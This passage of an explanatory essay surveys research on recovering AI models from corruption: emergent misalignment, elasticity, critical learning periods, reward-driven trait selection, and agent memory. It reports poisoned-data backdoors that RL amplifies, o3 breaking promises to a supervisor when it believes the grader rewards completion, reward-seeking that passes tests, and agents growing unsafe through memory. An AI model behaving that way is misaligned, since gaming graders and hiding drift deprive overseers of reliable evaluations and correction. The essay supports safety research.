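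They could also measure the toxic-persona feature directly. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. If the feature stays more active after realignment, some drift may remain despite the low score.

### Did the good data really do it?

The more recent *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how fast models recover. The researchers took models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both misalignment and realignment were very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Once they controlled for response length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared.

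Length could matter because fine-tuning teaches style along with content. If the good examples are longer than the bad ones, a model may learn a different style of answer, and its score may improve without much change in what it is disposed to do. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data, but it makes a quick improvement in the score weaker evidence of recovery than it seemed in 2025.

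The usual misalignment rate is also a flawed measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or its cutoff shifts the rate substantially for identical answers. The rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that fine-tuning has made incoherent can look malicious, then look reformed once it recovers its coherence. The paper's proposed benchmark therefore reports eight kinds of bad behavior alongside capability and coherence, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

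*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested recovery without retraining. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised the rate of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction that represented honesty, which they had measured before the fine-tuning. Two versions of this *steering* cut the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised scores on an honesty test from 46% to 79% and 75%, compared with the model's 56% before fine-tuning.

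Steering with the old direction still worked, so the bad data had not disrupted the model's representation of honesty. That supports the idea that emergent misalignment changes which existing tendencies a model uses. But the recovery was partial, and steering doesn't change the weights, so the corrupted behavior would presumably return once the steering stopped.

### Elasticity depends on which state came first

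Ji and colleagues give a more general reason why some training wears off. A language model that predicts a text well can also compress it, so in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) they used compression to measure how well a model retains each dataset it has learned from. Their theory has the effect of further training on each dataset changing inversely with the dataset's size:

change in fit ∝ 1 / size of the dataset.

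If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance should affect the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The model therefore tends to keep its pretraining behavior and lose its safety training, which Ji and colleagues call *elasticity*. In their experiments, the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

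Elasticity helps a model recover if it was trained to behave honestly before it was corrupted. When manipulators slip a small harmful dataset into the end of training, further training on other material should gradually remove its influence. If the harm was in the pretraining data and the developer added safety training afterwards, further training gradually removes the effect of the safety training instead. A larger model may therefore recover better from late corruption but worse from early corruption.

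The 10,000-fold figure is only an illustration, since the theory rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed. Ji and colleagues also could not test elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment because of the cost. Pretraining data contain villains as well as helpful people, so a model that reverts toward its pretraining won't necessarily become more honest. In one case, Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised it, and that fine-tuning on harmless, ordinary human-written data made this worse.

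Later results also suggest that a model's starting behavior doesn't fully determine how it ends up. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning predicts its behavior afterwards, but that particular behaviors can become much more or less common during training.

### Damage done early

Elasticity concerns behavior that training can still change in either direction. Some early damage seems to be harder to undo than that.

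In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures blurred as if by a cataract, then switched to clear ones. The networks learned normally if the switch came early, but if it came too late, their accuracy stayed lower however long they then trained on clear pictures. The sensitive period coincided with the early phase in which a healthy network improves fastest. Animals deprived of normal vision early in life show the same pattern.

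Biologists usually explain critical learning periods by chemical changes in the aging brain, which a neural network doesn't have. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them even in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, and traced them to the structure of the data and the number of layers. Part of the mechanism is competition between pathways. Once one pathway has learned a job, little error remains to train the other.

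A small example shows why depth matters. Let a network have two "eyes" that see the same signal, each with some noise of its own. The strength w of each pathway is the product of the weights in its L layers. If those weights start out equal, training changes w at the rate

L × w^(2 − 2/L) × f,

where f is how quickly the error would fall if w increased. With one layer, the rate depends only on f. With more layers it also depends on w, so a weak pathway learns slowly because it is weak.

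In the next case, one eye stays covered until the other is fully trained. With noise variance at 10% of the signal's, f for the covered eye is about 0.09 when it is uncovered, compared with 1 at the start of normal training. The table shows how long that eye's pathway takes to grow from a strength of 0.0001 to half its proper strength.

| Layers | Both eyes open from the start | One eye covered first |
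|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | 50 | 550 |

The network in this example eventually recovers. In practice, developers usually stop training or reduce the step size long before then, so corruption that fades slowly would look permanent. More complicated networks can also settle into a different solution.

These experiments withheld information from the networks but didn't teach them anything malicious, and the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. It's therefore a guess that harmful text early in pretraining would have a similar effect.

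Networks can also become worse at learning as training continues. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession and found that the networks' ability to learn new ones declined, sometimes severely. One cause is that some units end up producing zero for every input. Training adjusts a unit according to how its output affects the error, so a unit stuck at zero receives no correction. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets selected units during ordinary training, and it solved the problem in their experiments.

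In the error formula from the beginning, loss of plasticity makes k shrink as the system ages. If correction removes 10% of the error in the first round, and k falls by a tenth after every round, about 36% of the error remains however long correction continues. Loss of plasticity doesn't seem to have been a problem for GPT-4o, which changed a great deal after 120 examples. It is more of a threat to systems that train continually for years on new data.

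### What rewards can remove

Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so training can only reinforce behavior the model already produces.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how a trait spreads under such training, and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability. Then

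ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The covariance is positive if training favors answers that show the trait. The last term covers changes in the score of a given answer, and it is zero if the trait depends only on the text, as flattery does. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation becomes

Δp = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀),

where p is the share of answers with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it.

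Training can instill a trait that the reward doesn't target. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options, so training reinforced the habit along with the correct answers.

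Recovery depends on the sign of the covariance between harmfulness and reward. If harmful answers receive less reward than honest ones, further training reduces them. If they receive the same reward, training doesn't push the model back toward honesty, much as in the voter model. If they receive more, even honest training with an honest grader makes the corruption worse.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) demonstrated the last case. Poisoned fine-tuning data taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an "oracle" that an attacker controlled. At first the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on the kind of input used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other inputs, because the oracle gave correct answers and consulting it earned more reward.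 The oracle could also instill preferences for particular brands, which persisted when the models no longer consulted it.

A test before the reinforcement learning would probably have found almost nothing. A trait spreads slowly at first because its growth depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have the trait, and this product is tiny when p is tiny. If each round favors answers with the trait by 20% relative to the rest, a trait that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches only 0.6% after ten rounds, but 50% after 38.

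#### When the honest behavior has vanished

The factor p(1 − p) applies to recovery as well as corruption. If all of a model's answers are corrupt, training has no honest answers to reinforce, so recovery stalls even with a perfect grader.

In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote a group of eight answers to each question and learned by comparing them, with 1,600 groups in a run. If 0.1% of answers were honest, about 13 groups would contain an honest one, but at 0.001% probably none would. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold of this kind in a simulated task where an agent had to change course after its own failures. When too few groups were expected to contain a success with the new action, training only strengthened the old habit. Above the threshold, the agent discovered the new action and applied it generally. A larger training budget and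 showing the agent the same problem more than once both helped.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar rule for rewards. In its equation, the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group of answers, so progress stops once they all score the same. With its learning constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted gains across 318 runs fairly well (correlation 0.79).

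A developer could get around the threshold by first fine-tuning the model on a few honest examples, so that it produces some honest answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Reinforcement learning would then make those answers more common only if the grader scores them above dishonest ones.

The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the high-reward behavior that was more common at the start of training comes to dominate the others. If an honest method and a corrupt one both earn full reward, the model will probably end up using whichever it used more at the start.

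### Models that aim for the grade

Some harmful traits could earn full reward indefinitely. For example, a model might learn to do whatever its grader rewards. Such a *reward-seeker* behaves exactly like an honest model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model sides with its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is siding with the grader.

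Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model at different points in a training run that left out safety training. In the test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
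| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Results were similar for preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, training on tasks that rewarded cheating widened the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

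This drift came from the training process itself rather than a manipulator, but it is still a serious problem for recovery. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and a developer who trained against promise-breaking could easily conclude from that result that the model had been repaired. Højmark and colleagues point out that such training may only update the model's beliefs about what earns reward. Adding more varied tests won't necessarily help, because a reward-seeker that guesses the grader's preferences correctly passes those too. In the Price equation, the covariance between reward-seeking and reward is then zero or positive, so selection does not reduce reward-seeking.

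The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so we don't know which difference matters.

The variety of the training may be one factor. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. In a simplified version of the argument, ten environments split 100 rounds of training equally, and each round multiplies the odds of a strategy that works there by 1.2. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced for ten rounds, so its odds grow about sixfold. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so its odds grow about 80 million times over the 100 rounds. It could start out ten million times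 rarer than the habit and still overtake it.

Van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a formal framework for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which gives researchers a shared way to test arguments like this one. If the toy model's prediction holds, the broad training that makes models more capable would also make this kind of drift harder to reverse.

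### Deleting a memory

An agent can change even when its weights don't. It may save lessons from past tasks and read them before the next one, or write small programs and reuse them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such changes *misevolution* when they lead to harm. They found that agents became less safe as their memories accumulated and introduced security flaws through the tools they made and reused. These problems affected even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

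Drift that is stored only in an agent's memory and tools is, in principle, the easiest kind to reverse. If the weights have not changed, wiping the memory and tools restores the original agent exactly. The wipe also deletes what the agent learned from honest use, just as a full reset of a YouTube account deletes the genuine history, so the agent does not end up as it would have after honest use alone.

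Deleting only the bad note is more precise, but somebody has to find it first, and by then it may have influenced other notes. Suppose an agent has 100 notes, one of them corrupt, and reads ten at random before writing each new one. In the worst case, where reading a corrupt note always introduces its error into the new one, more than half of the next 100 notes will usually contain the error, and deleting the original won't remove it from them. If the agent recorded which notes it had read before writing each new one, an operator could trace the corrupt note's descendants and delete those as well. Programs the agent wrote as tools need the same treatment, because a flawed program keeps working after the agent has forgotten why it wrote it.

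Each training step adjusts many of the same weights, so the influence of a bad example mixes with everything the model learns later and can't be deleted separately. The only exact way to remove it is to retrain without the example from a point before it was introduced. However, suppressing the misbehavior through further training doesn't require anyone to find the cause. Wang and colleagues suppressed most of it by training on correct health advice, which didn't address the insecure code at all. An operator who deleted an agent's notes at random would have no reason to expect a similar result.

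Drift in an agent's memory can also become drift in a model's weights. If a company trains its next model on records of what its agents did, lessons from a corrupt note pass into the new model's weights, and deleting the note afterwards does not remove them. The easiest time to check an agent's memory is therefore before anyone uses its work as training data.
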